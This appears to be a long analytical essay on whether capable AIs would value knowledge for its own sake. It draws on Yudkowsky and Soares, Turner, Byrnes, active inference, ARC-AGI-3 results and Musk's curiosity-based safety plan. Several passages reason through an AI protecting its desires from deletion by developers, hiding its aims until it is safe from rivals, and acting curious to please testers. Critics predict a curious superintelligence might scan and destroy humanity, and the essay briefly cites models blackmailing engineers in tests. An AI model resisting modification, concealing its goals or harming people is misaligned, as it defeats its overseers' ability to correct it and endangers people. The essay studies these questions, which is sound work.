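People open car doors to go somewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it would be strange to wish for a drug that made opening them delightful. The drug wouldn't help anyone buy groceries, and an addict might keep opening and closing the door without ever getting in. Likewise, chess players protect their pawns when this helps them win, and would probably play worse if they grew fond of them. An AI that already investigates whenever it is useful would find it similarly strange to want a pill that made it curious.

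Pleasure would not be a good enough reason for an AI to take a pill that made it value knowledge for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It correctly predicts that if it rebuilt itself to pursue happiness, it would be happy and never want to change back. It also predicts that it would make fewer cubes, so it refuses. Most people would refuse a pill that made them care only about titanium cubes, even though they would be glad afterwards if they took it. An AI that did want to feel good would still have little reason to take the curiosity pill, because it could make itself feel good all the time rather than only when it discovered something.

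People sometimes cultivate a desire because it is useful. A student who finds accounting dull may try to get interested in it because she knows she should study but can't make herself do it. An AI that reliably acted on its estimates wouldn't have this problem. If it noticed that it was investigating too little, it could double its estimate of what an unexplained oddity is worth, and halve it again if the extra work wasn't useful. A new desire would be harder to undo, because the AI would want to keep it.

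An AI without curiosity might still build curious machines. When training a simple robot to explore a cave, it might give the robot a curiosity bonus, as an engineer would, without wanting one itself.

### Would an AI delete its own curiosity?

The cube-making AI refuses happiness because it judges the change by its present goals. An AI that already wanted discoveries for their own sake would judge losing that desire the same way.

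Suppose an AI values each solar panel it builds and each discovery it makes at 1 point. If it lost its desire for discovery, it would build more panels and make only discoveries that helped it build them.

| | Panels | Discoveries | Total by its present goals | Total by its goals after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps the desire | 80 | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| It deletes the desire | 100 | 10 | 110 | 100 |

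The AI has to decide whether to give up the desire while it still has it, and keeping the desire serves its present goals better, even though the AI would be glad afterward to have lost it.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that some AIs might prefer to pursue information "in an emotional way". An AI that wanted only solar panels would still have good reason to remove a craving for surprise. An AI that wanted to understand the world might also remove that craving if it kept drawing the AI to televisions showing random static, just as a historian who loves her work might delete a distracting game from her phone.

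An AI might also give up a desire that it did endorse, if keeping it meant losing too much else that it valued. If deleting the desire let it build 150 panels, its total would be 160 and it would go ahead. Often it could do better by building panels until it was safe from rivals and then turning to discovery. Until then, it would look much like an AI with no interest in discovery.

Developers can remove a desire whether or not the AI endorses it. A company that pays for every hour of computing has a reason to penalise a programming agent for reading files unrelated to its task. Such training might gradually remove useless curiosity before the AI could protect it. An AI that changes itself for efficiency, however, has a reason to remove only the drives that it doesn't endorse, or that it values less than what it would gain by removing them.

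### How human would the surviving drive be?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that might want 200 different things, none of them much like what people want. One is code that uses memory elegantly. Such code once helped the AI reach another goal, and training made the preference permanent before the AI outgrew that goal. Here a means has become an end, which they concede may happen in language models. They add that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about information. So they agree with some of their critics that training can produce new ends.

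Even a small difference in what counts as new could matter a great deal. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* describes imaginary aliens who are happy to repeat one level of a video game as long as the colours change slightly. It also describes aliens who get bored so much more easily than we do that they might look at one day in one person's life and ignore the rest of humanity.

A capable AI's curiosity may resemble ours in outline. Every learner meets some things it already knows and others it can't learn, and a useful drive for information should steer it away from both. Language models also learn from text written largely by curious people. But human curiosity includes much that a learner doesn't need, such as a fascination with the neighbours' quarrels, so an AI could still be drawn to very different questions.

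### Rewarded until it becomes an end

One of the best arguments against Yudkowsky and Soares comes from a theory of how reward shapes a mind. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that a reward strengthens the patterns of thought that led to it. If someone enjoys a pizza with friends, the enjoyment strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends". Most of these thoughts are about pizza and friends rather than pleasure.

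Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The rewards strengthen whatever made the robot notice the rubbish and carry it to the bin. Turner expects the robot to end up caring about clearing away rubbish, and not mainly about the button. If it were intelligent enough, it would avoid pressing the button itself, because doing so would make it care about pressing buttons and stop clearing away rubbish. In shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, a mind's values are separate influences on its decisions, each of which grew out of past rewards in certain kinds of situation.

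The reasoning in Turner's essay also applies to curiosity, though the essay is not about it. An AI that trains on thousands of tasks will often succeed because it first looked into something it didn't understand. Checking a puzzling detail can help with both solving a maze and writing a sonnet, whereas knowing how to turn corners helps only with the maze. Rewards from many tasks would therefore strengthen the habit of investigating. If investigation helped in 95 tasks out of 100 and wasted a little time in the other five, an AI that always investigated would score almost as well as one that did so only when it helped. Training would do little to stop the habit from becoming a desire. Once the AI cared about finding things out, it would have a reason to protect that desire, just as the robot has a reason to leave the button alone.

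Training might instead teach the AI when investigation is useful. Evolution is an imperfect precedent, because it shaped animals' drives long before any animal could plan far ahead. A language model can often already reason about what information is for when developers start rewarding it for completing tasks. Such a model might treat investigation as a means from the start, and the rewards would then strengthen that way of thinking.

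In a later essay on his website, TurnTrout, Turner stands by his main claims but withdraws one argument. He had thought that an AI was unlikely to learn to seek reward because it would have no concept of reward early in its training. But language models are trained on text about reward before developers start to give them any. That text also covers curiosity and how much people admire it, so a model may already produce thoughts like "I want to understand this", which rewards could then strengthen.

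Turner warns against taking an AI's statements about what it wants at face value. An AI that says it wants reward may be using the word loosely, repeating what it has read about AIs, seeking reward for some other purpose, or wanting it for its own sake. The same possibilities apply to an AI that says it is curious.

Not everyone accepts Turner's account of reward. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an online forum, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that many kinds of reinforcement learning produce systems that aim at the reward itself. The disagreement matters for machines trained with a curiosity bonus. If Turner is right, a machine rewarded for finding new rooms might come to want to see new rooms, which would be something like a desire for knowledge. If Branwen is right, it would want the bonus instead, and tampering with the program that calculates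 the bonus would satisfy it just as well.

### Curiosity as a way to get started

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI built like a brain might behave, thinks such an AI would need a curiosity drive from the start. In *Two subsystems*, an essay last revised in 2026, he divides the brain into two parts. One makes up more than 90 per cent of its volume and learns from scratch, so its output is useless at first. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn circuits and sends rewards to the learning part. It might, for example, reward a squirrel for burying nuts.

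An AI built on this plan would start out knowing nothing about the world or itself. It couldn't estimate the value of information, because it wouldn't yet have learned that information was useful. Byrnes therefore assumes that it would need an inborn drive to explore.

Byrnes thinks developers could probably switch this drive off later. His example is a knowledgeable AI that is trying to invent a better solar cell. It looks for new information, and even for surprises, because it has learned from experience that they help with inventing. It acts as if it were innately curious, but it uses curiosity as a means. Byrnes reaches much the same conclusion as Yudkowsky and Soares about a mature AI, although he thinks it needs to start with a curiosity drive.

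Byrnes also doubts that curiosity alone would teach an AI much about the world. The AI might spend eternity looking for deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds, or ignore the world and keep working through Rule 110, a simple procedure that generates endlessly complicated patterns. Babies seem to be born with mechanisms that direct their attention to faces and speech, and Byrnes expects an AI would need something similar.

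Switching off the drive might not remove the desires that had grown out of it. By then the AI would have been rewarded many times for finding things out, and if Turner is right, it might have come to want to find things out for its own sake. Byrnes says that explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, come from a complicated interaction between inborn drives and learning. The goal of understanding the world could therefore outlast the drive that led to it. It might also fade, as a learned liking often does when the rewards stop. When researchers phased out a curiosity bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' scores collapsed, but those agents couldn't reason about why exploring had been useful.

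Some AIs don't have to start by exploring. A language model gets much of its knowledge from text people have chosen for it, so it may have learned that information is useful before it has to look for any.

### Does every general learner need curiosity?

Schmidhuber sees curiosity as part of what makes a learner general. A machine that does one job can rely on its trainer for the right examples, but one that faces unforeseen problems needs a good model of the whole world and can't know in advance which facts will matter. It should therefore look for whatever improves its model fastest, and a reward for learning progress makes it do so. Schmidhuber thinks this drive explains the behaviour of babies, scientists and artists. If he is right, an AI without it would be less general. Greater intelligence might not end an AI's curiosity, because a better model can reveal patterns that a simpler one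 would miss.

This is a strong case for seeking information with no particular purpose in mind, but a weaker one for wanting information that serves no purpose at all. An AI that expects unforeseen problems has a practical reason to improve its model of the world, and that reason weakens as the AI runs out of problems or time.

Theorists have also described a very general learner, AIXI, that has no reward for curiosity. This idealised agent can in principle learn about any world that a computer could simulate. It seeks only the rewards it receives from outside, and explores when it expects that to bring more of them. No computer could run AIXI, and Turner knows of no way to train real AIs to be more and more like it. AIXI's behaviour also depends heavily on its initial beliefs. If it were almost certain that any unfamiliar action would be a disaster, it would never try one and so never discover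 its mistake. A strong enough drive for learning could have led it to try such an action anyway.

On his website, Gwern argues that curiosity emerges only in certain agents in certain environments. The environment must be novel enough that evolution can't prepare the agent for everything, but not so novel that learning is useless. The agent must also be able to use what it learns, and live long enough for the benefits to outweigh the effort of learning. Plants are never curious, and plant-eating animals are not very curious. By this reasoning, an AI that started with enormous knowledge might have little use for a curiosity drive, however general its abilities.

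### Curiosity inside the objective

Some researchers think curiosity need not be an extra drive, because it is already part of what any agent tries to do. In active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed, agents act to keep surprise low. Surprise means how improbable an observation is according to the agent's own model of the world. Surprise is usually too hard to calculate, so the agent minimises free energy, which is never lower than the surprise. It can do this by changing its beliefs or the world.

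To choose between plans, the agent compares their expected free energy, which Friston and colleagues introduced in 2015. One way to write it is

expected free energy = −E[log P(*o*)] − expected information gain

where *o* is what the agent will observe and E is the average over what might happen. The theory treats preferences as a kind of expectation, so P(*o*) is high for the observations that the agent wants. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest total.

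Suppose an agent that likes coffee gives "coffee" a probability of 0.8 and "no coffee" a probability of 0.2. A familiar café always has coffee. A new café either always has it or never does, and the agent thinks the two possibilities are equally likely.

| Plan | −E[log P(*o*)], in bits | Information gain, in bits | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar café | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| New café | 1.32 | 1 | 0.32 |

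The two plans are equally good. If the agent liked coffee more and gave it a probability of 0.9, the totals would be 0.15 and 0.74, and it would go to the familiar café. If it liked coffee less, it would try the new one.

The formula counts learning about the new café as one full bit even on the agent's last day, when the information can't help with any later decision. An agent that followed this formula would therefore want information as an end, alongside its other ends.

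If this formula followed from the need to keep surprise low, any agent that managed to do so might have to be curious. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, argue that it doesn't follow. The free energy that an agent minimises in perception includes a penalty for changing its beliefs, so that it doesn't read too much into a single observation. They extended this quantity to future observations as directly as they could, and called the result the free energy of the future. In this version, the agent tries to get what it prefers while learning as little as possible. The two quantities are related by

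expected free energy = free energy of the future − expected information gain

The free energy of the future is 0.32 for the familiar café and 1.32 for the new one, so the agent would never try the new one. Millidge and colleagues conclude that expected free energy rewards information "by construction". They don't object to curious agents, and they propose another objective that rewards information just as much. It measures how far the future the agent predicts differs from the future it wants.

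Later work has strengthened the connection to ordinary free energy. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, show that an agent can plan by minimising ordinary free energy and still seek information if its model includes "epistemic priors", which make informative plans and observations more probable from the start. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) uses the same approach. Nuijten and colleagues find that these priors are necessary and sufficient for the information-seeking that distinguishes active inference from standard planning methods. The mathematics is now more unified, but the agent is curious only because somebody put the priors into its model.

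Active inference may have a deeper justification. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) says that expected free energy gets its form from a more fundamental, physics-based version of the theory. Millidge and colleagues also do not rule out a derivation for agents that act continuously rather than in steps. Without such a derivation, active inference is a way to build a curious AI but not a reason to expect every capable AI to be curious.

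### The dark room

Active inference and related theories of the brain face a well-known puzzle. An agent that wants to avoid surprise could simply sit in a dark, silent room. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, explain why some obvious answers fail. For example, hunger alone would not make the agent leave, because the agent could easily predict that it would get hungrier and then die.

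One reply is that surprise depends on what the agent expects. In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) argue that most agents avoid being shut in a dark room because they would be very surprised to find themselves there. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) describe goals as predictions that an agent holds with great confidence. Some are inborn, while others come from habit or other people.

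Sun and Firestone worry that this reply could explain anything. People would leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave, and dance because they predict that they won't stay still. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, they add that people often try to prove their own predictions wrong. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may ask her friends to stop her. This is easy to explain if she believes one thing and wants another, but harder if her wants are themselves predictions.

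Another reply is that exploring causes surprise now but prevents more of it later. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent which plans far enough ahead will therefore be curious, and that the terms for seeking information arise naturally from the mathematics. But *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, published the same year by three of the four authors, says that one such term is there by construction. *Curious Inferences* acknowledges several versions of expected free energy. If some reward information and others penalise it, whether the agent is curious depends on which version its designer chooses.

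If curiosity only prevents later surprises, it is a means. Sun and Firestone mention terminally ill people who take the trip they have always dreamed of, although they have little time left to benefit from what they learn. Long-term avoidance of surprise doesn't explain such a trip. The formula for expected free energy could explain it, because it assigns value to information however little time is left.

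### Where the predictions differ

Both sides expect a capable AI to investigate a lot while it still has problems to solve, so how much it investigates then is poor evidence for either side. They disagree about whether it would keep investigating once it could no longer use the answers.

| Situation | An AI that only calculates what information is worth | An AI that also wants knowledge for its own sake |
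|---|---|---|
| It can buy an answer that it is sure it will never use | Refuses at any price | Buys it if the price is low enough |
| It can remove its interest in useless questions | Has no such interest, or removes it | Refuses unless it would gain a lot elsewhere |
| It has found the best way to reach all its other goals | Stops investigating | Keeps some resources for investigation |
| It is in its last hour of operation and can no longer affect anything else | Stops investigating | May continue |

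The critics of Yudkowsky and Soares also differ among themselves. Byrnes would expect an AI to keep asking useful questions if developers switched off its inborn curiosity. On Turner's account, it might also keep asking useless ones, especially of the kinds that had led to rewards in training. Schmidhuber's learner would keep moving to whatever it could learn fastest, and lose interest once it had learned it. An agent that minimised expected free energy would equally value a bit of information about anything in its model, whether black holes or a stranger's shoe size.

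Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about calculation, they could be right about how strange an AI's interests would be. Suppose an AI spent its spare time comparing how thousands of old programs used memory, with no practical purpose. It would want some knowledge for its own sake, but few people would share its interest.

None of these tests is easy to run. An AI might give something up for a useless answer because it thought its developers wanted it to be curious, and the answer would then be useful for pleasing them. It might also refuse an answer because it planned to satisfy its curiosity later, with more resources. A test in the AI's last hour would be more revealing, because the AI could gain nothing by pleasing its developers and could not put off its curiosity.

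## Are today's AI systems curious?

Language models already spend much of their time finding things out. An agent that has to fix a bug will often read the surrounding files, run the program and search the web before it changes any code. This behavior doesn't show why the agent investigates.

A model may be skilled at exploring, meaning it finds out what it needs in few steps. It may have a trained habit of exploring, which continues even where exploring doesn't help. It may have a curious manner, asking questions and calling things fascinating. Or it may have a stable preference for finding things out, which would lead it to give something up for an answer in many different situations. A model could have the skill, the habit and the manner without wanting knowledge for its own sake.

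### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems, launched ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games. The foundation describes their design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square, but isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to rely on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity.

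For each level that an AI finishes,

level score = (moves a person needs / moves the AI needs)²

Ten people try each game, and the human benchmark for a level is roughly the median number of moves among those who finish it. An AI that takes 20 moves on a level where the benchmark is 10 scores 25 per cent. Moves the AI makes to find out how the game works count as much as moves that bring it closer to winning.

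The best score in March was 0.50 per cent. By July it had reached 7.78 per cent, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Later scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses, Standard and Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's own reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The table combines these results with the latest ones, from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

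| Model | Date | Official or Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | – |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is only partly right, since scores on the foundation's own setup also rose from under 1 per cent to 81.2 per cent in eight months. But the harness, the software around the model, clearly matters. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning between moves and condensed its history. With these two settings, it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup.

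Both settings help the model remember what it has already found out, but neither gives it a reason to explore more. The simulated bird also gained more from a better memory than from curiosity. So much of what looks like better exploration can come from remembering more.

High scores could also come from shortcuts. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, found that simple tricks work on all 25 games the foundation has published. Ten needed a single blind move, and several others needed the same action repeated many times. This is a good reason to ignore scores on the published games, but it doesn't affect the table, because the foundation ranks models only on games it has kept private. Liew also built an agent around a very small language model. The agent solved four of the published games when it had a separate phase for exploring, and scored zero without that phase.

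### Exploring in order to win

*ARC-AGI-3* says that a player must choose its goals based partly on its "own intrinsic drive". But the prompt at launch told each model that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win. In these games, exploring is a means to winning.

The scoring also penalises exploring for longer than necessary. If a person finishes a level in 20 moves, an AI that also takes 20 scores 100 per cent, but one that spends five more moves on a corridor that leads nowhere scores 64 per cent. A model with a nearly perfect score has therefore explored little more than it needed to. An agent that only calculated what information was worth would play like this, but so would a curious person who badly wanted to win.

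The launch prompt didn't mention that extra moves would lower the score, so a model that loved finding things out might have kept exploring. Most of the best players now finish quickly, but this is only weak evidence that they lack that love, because developers train models to complete tasks and that training may have taught them not to take extra time.

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested exploration by describing rows of levers with unknown rewards to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and letting the models choose repeatedly. The models often gave up on the best lever after a few unlucky pulls and never tried it again. Only GPT-4 did well, and only when it reasoned step by step and the researchers gave it a summary of how often each lever had produced a reward. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), Jiang, Jiang and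 colleagues cite this work as evidence that language agents don't explore reliably without a lot of help. Results on ARC-AGI-3 have since made that judgement out of date for the strongest models, though a good record of past results was already essential to success in 2024.

### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Developers often train a model to reason by rewarding it only when its final answer is correct. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that this makes rewards rare, as in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, because the model has to get many steps right before it receives one. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that rewarding accuracy alone can also make a model explore less as training goes on, until its progress stalls.

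Curiosity bonuses are one remedy, but the older ones don't transfer easily to language models. Counting visits is little use when a model can write too many different answers to count. Bonuses based on prediction error or random network distillation require extra networks, which are awkward to add to something as large as a language model. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) avoids both problems by computing the bonus from the numbers inside the model as it processes an answer. *Reasoning with Exploration* instead adds a limited reward for points in the reasoning where the model's prediction of the next word is uncertain.

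The method in *CDE* (2025), short for curiosity-driven exploration, is simple enough to work through. Its main bonus is high when the model gives an answer that the model itself finds unlikely:

bonus = −(1/*T*) × Σ log P(word)

The sum runs over the answer's *T* words, or more exactly the pieces of words that the model writes one at a time, and P(word) is the probability the model gave each one. The researchers then limit how much the bonus can add:

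total reward = task reward + the smaller of (α × bonus) and (|task reward| / κ)

Suppose α is 0.5, κ is 4, and a correct answer earns 1 point. If a model solves a problem by a familiar route, giving each word a probability of 80 per cent, its bonus is 0.22. Half of that is added to the point, for a total of 1.11. If it solves the problem by an unusual route, at 40 per cent a word, the bonus is 0.92. Half of that would be 0.46, but the limit is 0.25, so the total is 1.25. Training now favours the unusual route, although both are correct.

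If a wrong answer loses 1 point, a confident mistake ends up at −0.89 and a hesitant one at −0.75, so the model loses more when it is confident. If a wrong answer earns 0 instead, the limit on the bonus is also 0, so the answer earns nothing, however unlikely it is. Without a limit, a model could collect the bonus by writing unlikely nonsense. The full method adds a second bonus for answers when several estimates of their value disagree. Together, the two bonuses raised scores by about 3 points on AIME, a set of difficult problems from a school mathematics competition.

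Calling this "curiosity" is generous. The bonus rewards the model for producing text that it had predicted was unlikely, and an odd phrase counts as much as a new idea. The model can get the bonus without learning anything about the world. The bonus also stops when training ends, so any curiosity that users see afterwards is at most a habit learned from it.

### Exploring because later attempts pay

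Jiang and colleagues got a small language model to explore without any curiosity bonus. In ordinary training, a model attempts a task several times and each attempt is rewarded separately, so it gains nothing by using one attempt to learn how the task works. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts in a row. After each failure, the model writes itself a note about what went wrong. If a later attempt succeeds, the earlier ones receive part of the reward.

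Suppose a model has two attempts at a game. It can guess both times, with a 50% chance of winning each, or it can use the first attempt to learn how the game works and then be sure of winning the second. A win on the second attempt counts γ times as much as a win on the first.

| γ | Guessing twice | Exploring, then winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

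Exploring is the better plan only if γ is above two thirds. Jiang and colleagues normally set γ to 0.6, but 0.9 worked better in Minesweeper, where the player has to work out which squares hide mines.

The table compares LaMer with the strongest of four ordinary training methods. It shows how often each model had succeeded by its first, second and third attempts.

| Task | Training | By the first | By the second | By the third |
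|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | Ordinary | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Online shopping | Ordinary | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Online shopping | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |

In Minesweeper and online shopping, the LaMer model did worse at first and much better later, as one would expect if it was giving up some early success to gain information. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the player can see the whole board, so there was nothing hidden to explore. The improvement there must come from learning from mistakes, and some of the improvement in the other two tasks probably does too.

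What the model learned also helped it with tasks it had not practised. Jiang and colleagues trained models on four kinds of simulated household chore and tested them on two others. On chores that involved cooling something, the LaMer model succeeded 81.0 per cent of the time and the ordinary model 58.1 per cent. The LaMer model took about twice as long to train.

This is the clearest case so far of a language model that explores because exploring leads to reward. It is harder to tell whether exploring has become a habit. People in the horizon task explored less when they had only one choice left. If the LaMer model were told that it had a single attempt and still used it to explore, it would be exploring when that could no longer help, which would be unsurprising on Turner's account of how reward shapes a mind. If it used the attempt to try to win, it would have learned when exploring is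 worthwhile.

### A curious manner

Some developers want their models to seem curious. Anthropic began training curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness into its models with Claude 3, according to its post *Claude's Character* (2024). The model wrote messages that would bring out a trait, wrote several replies to each, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the character. Further training then made replies like the highest-ranked ones more common. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 also lists curiosity, calm, warmth and courage among the traits the company hopes for.

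These documents are good evidence of what Anthropic wants but much weaker evidence of what Claude wants, because training of this kind rewards replies that sound curious, and a model can learn to write such replies without being curious.

*The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) measured curiosity in models by having people record whether each reply contained a real request for information. One prompt was a remark that football matches in Brazil come with unusual social rituals. A model that asks about popular traditions in Brazilian football passes, but one that says it is intrigued and then describes the singing and dancing itself does not. This rule is sensible because the second model expresses interest without trying to find anything out.

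A model may ask even a real question for the user's benefit rather than its own. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) classifies the questions that models ask users and separates curious ones from those that only look like questions. In a study with people, reflective and exploratory questions from a model could encourage users to stay curious. A teacher who already knows the answer asks questions for the same reason. The study measures curiosity only as it appears in conversation, where asking a good question is also a good way to please the user.

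Questionnaires are no better, given Turner's warning about taking an AI's statements of what it wants at face value.

### Do models prefer finding out?

Developers have begun to test what models choose as well as what they say. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 choose between pairs of tasks and described the results in the system card, the report that accompanied the model's release in 2025. The model avoided harmful tasks and tended to prefer creative, helpful and philosophical ones.

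The test wasn't designed to detect curiosity, though a liking for philosophical conversation looks a little like it. A model may choose a philosophical task because it likes producing that kind of text, which it can do without learning anything. The model also gave up very little by choosing, since the tasks were about equally easy. Hume's mathematicians enjoyed following a proof more than having the result, and a choice between tasks wouldn't distinguish one pleasure from the other.

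There is also some reason to doubt that a trained preference would be stable. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If that holds for curiosity, a model that asks many questions in a chat might show no interest in anything while checking invoices.

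Results from elsewhere also suggest that the effects of training may not carry over to situations unlike the training material. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about badly behaved AIs before it was trained to reason through problems. The model then behaved worse on tests that resembled the documents. The effect tended to vanish after the reasoning training, and it never carried over to more realistic tests. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reviews attempts to stop models from blackmailing engineers in fictional scenarios. Training on similar scenarios suppressed the blackmail in those scenarios but did not make the models behave better in separate audits.

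None of these experiments concerned curiosity, and not every attempt fails. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in a quite different set of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. One guess is that a model that had learned why understanding is worth having might likewise stay curious in situations its trainers never considered.

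### What a better test would look like

The uselessness test would give better evidence of whether a model is curious than any of this. To pass, a model would have to give up reward on its task to get information it couldn't use, with no user to please.

A game like those in ARC-AGI-3 would be a good place to try it. Suppose a locked door halfway through a level hides the explanation of a puzzling pattern that the model has seen since the start but that has no bearing on winning. Opening the door lowers the model's score. The experimenters tell the model all this, make this the last game of the session, and erase the model's memory afterwards so that the explanation can't help with anything later. They vary the penalty from zero to a large part of the score.

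The game should also have a second door, at the same price, that leads to something the model already knows, because people in the largest lottery experiment paid even for signals that told them nothing new. Finally, the experimenters should repeat the game after telling the model to be brief and businesslike. That instruction ought to suppress a curious manner of speaking but leave any preference for new information intact.

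| What the model has | Door to a new answer | Door to a known answer | New answer, businesslike instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only skill at exploring | Leaves it shut | Leaves it shut | Leaves it shut |
| A habit of exploring | Opens it | Often opens it | Opens it |
| A curious manner | May open it to stay in character | Leaves it shut | Leaves it shut |
| A preference for finding out | Opens it if the price is low enough | Leaves it shut | Opens it if the price is low enough |

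Points in a game may not matter to a model, in which case giving them up is no sacrifice. The experimenters would first have to show that the model makes an extra effort to earn them, for example by choosing a longer route that earns more points. They might use the reward from training instead, but then every visit to the door that gave up reward would make the next one less likely, and the experiment would gradually train away what it was meant to measure.

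Even with no user in the conversation, the model might also guess that the experiment was about curiosity and open the door to please its developers. Experimenters could make this less likely by never mentioning curiosity and by placing the door in the middle of a long, ordinary job. For example, the door could be an oddly named file unrelated to the bug the model is fixing.

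## Would an AI that valued knowledge be good for people?

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, thinks a very capable AI that wanted knowledge for its own sake would be good for humanity. He has based his plan for keeping advanced AI safe on this idea.

### Musk's argument

Musk argued in online discussions in 2023 that an AI that was as curious as possible and trying to understand the universe would favour people, because "humanity is just much more interesting than not" (quoted in the blogger Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, 2023). He said that Earth, for example, is far more interesting than Mars. He preferred this plan to programming morality into an AI, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI with a detailed description of good behaviour could flip and do the opposite.

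He gave a longer version in *Elon Musk* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI can't understand the universe if it doesn't exist, so it would want intelligence to last and spread. It would also want there to be many kinds of intelligence. And it would want to understand what becomes of humanity, which it can find out only if humanity has a future. Musk said that all this was likely rather than certain, and that trying was better than not trying.

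On 20 October 2026, Elon Musk repeated the argument to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, on the podcast *The Builders*. In TMTPost's *Musk's Latest Interview* (2026), an edited Chinese translation, he says he expects a curious AI to support humanity in order to see how humanity develops. He adds that a future in which people live on several planets is more interesting than a universe without people.

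In other interviews that year he added more goals. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), published in July, he still called curiosity and truth-seeking the most important things for AI safety, but he also wanted AI to care about humanity and want people to be happy. In December he suggested to *Tablet* magazine that an AI could aim to maximise humanity's total freedom of action, according to a Chinese summary by Huxiu (2026). Neither goal depends on people being interesting, so an AI that cared about people's happiness would look after them even if they were dull.

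Schmidhuber has similarly said in talks and interviews that curious AIs will be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilisation, at least for a while, and will therefore want to protect both. He expects most of them to leave for space, where there is far more energy, and to take more interest in one another than in people. A temporary fascination fits his theory, in which a learner is rewarded for progress and loses interest in whatever it has finished learning. People could hold such an AI's attention only if they kept changing in ways it hadn't foreseen but could learn from.

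### What scientists do to fruit flies

Alexander replies that plenty of researchers find fruit flies fascinating, and that the flies are usually harmed as a result. A geneticist who wants to know what a gene does will breed flies without it, even if that leaves them unable to fly. An AI might likewise find human misery more interesting than human happiness, or make half of humanity miserable to compare the two halves. Human curiosity isn't reassuring either, since people who read history for pleasure would often rather read about wars than long periods of peace.

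Even if the AI found happy people interesting, its interest might not last. Alexander points out that scientists have occasionally built colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen. Once the scientists knew, they went back to experiments such as timing how long a rat struggles before it drowns.

The AI might not need living people. It could dissect a few thousand, work out the general principles and then run simulations. If it cared only about some aspects of human life, the simulations could leave out everything else, much as the computer game *SimCity* represents citizens as little more than a set of preferences about traffic. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals, run simulations until it lost interest, and then take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

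Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

If an AI learned the same amount each time the number of people it studied increased tenfold, it would learn nearly 40 per cent as much from 8,000 people as from 8 billion. If it kept only the 8,000, it could study something less familiar with the land and energy that everyone else had needed. Freedom would also hinder its research, because free people can refuse to take part in a study.

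### Reasons to leave people alone

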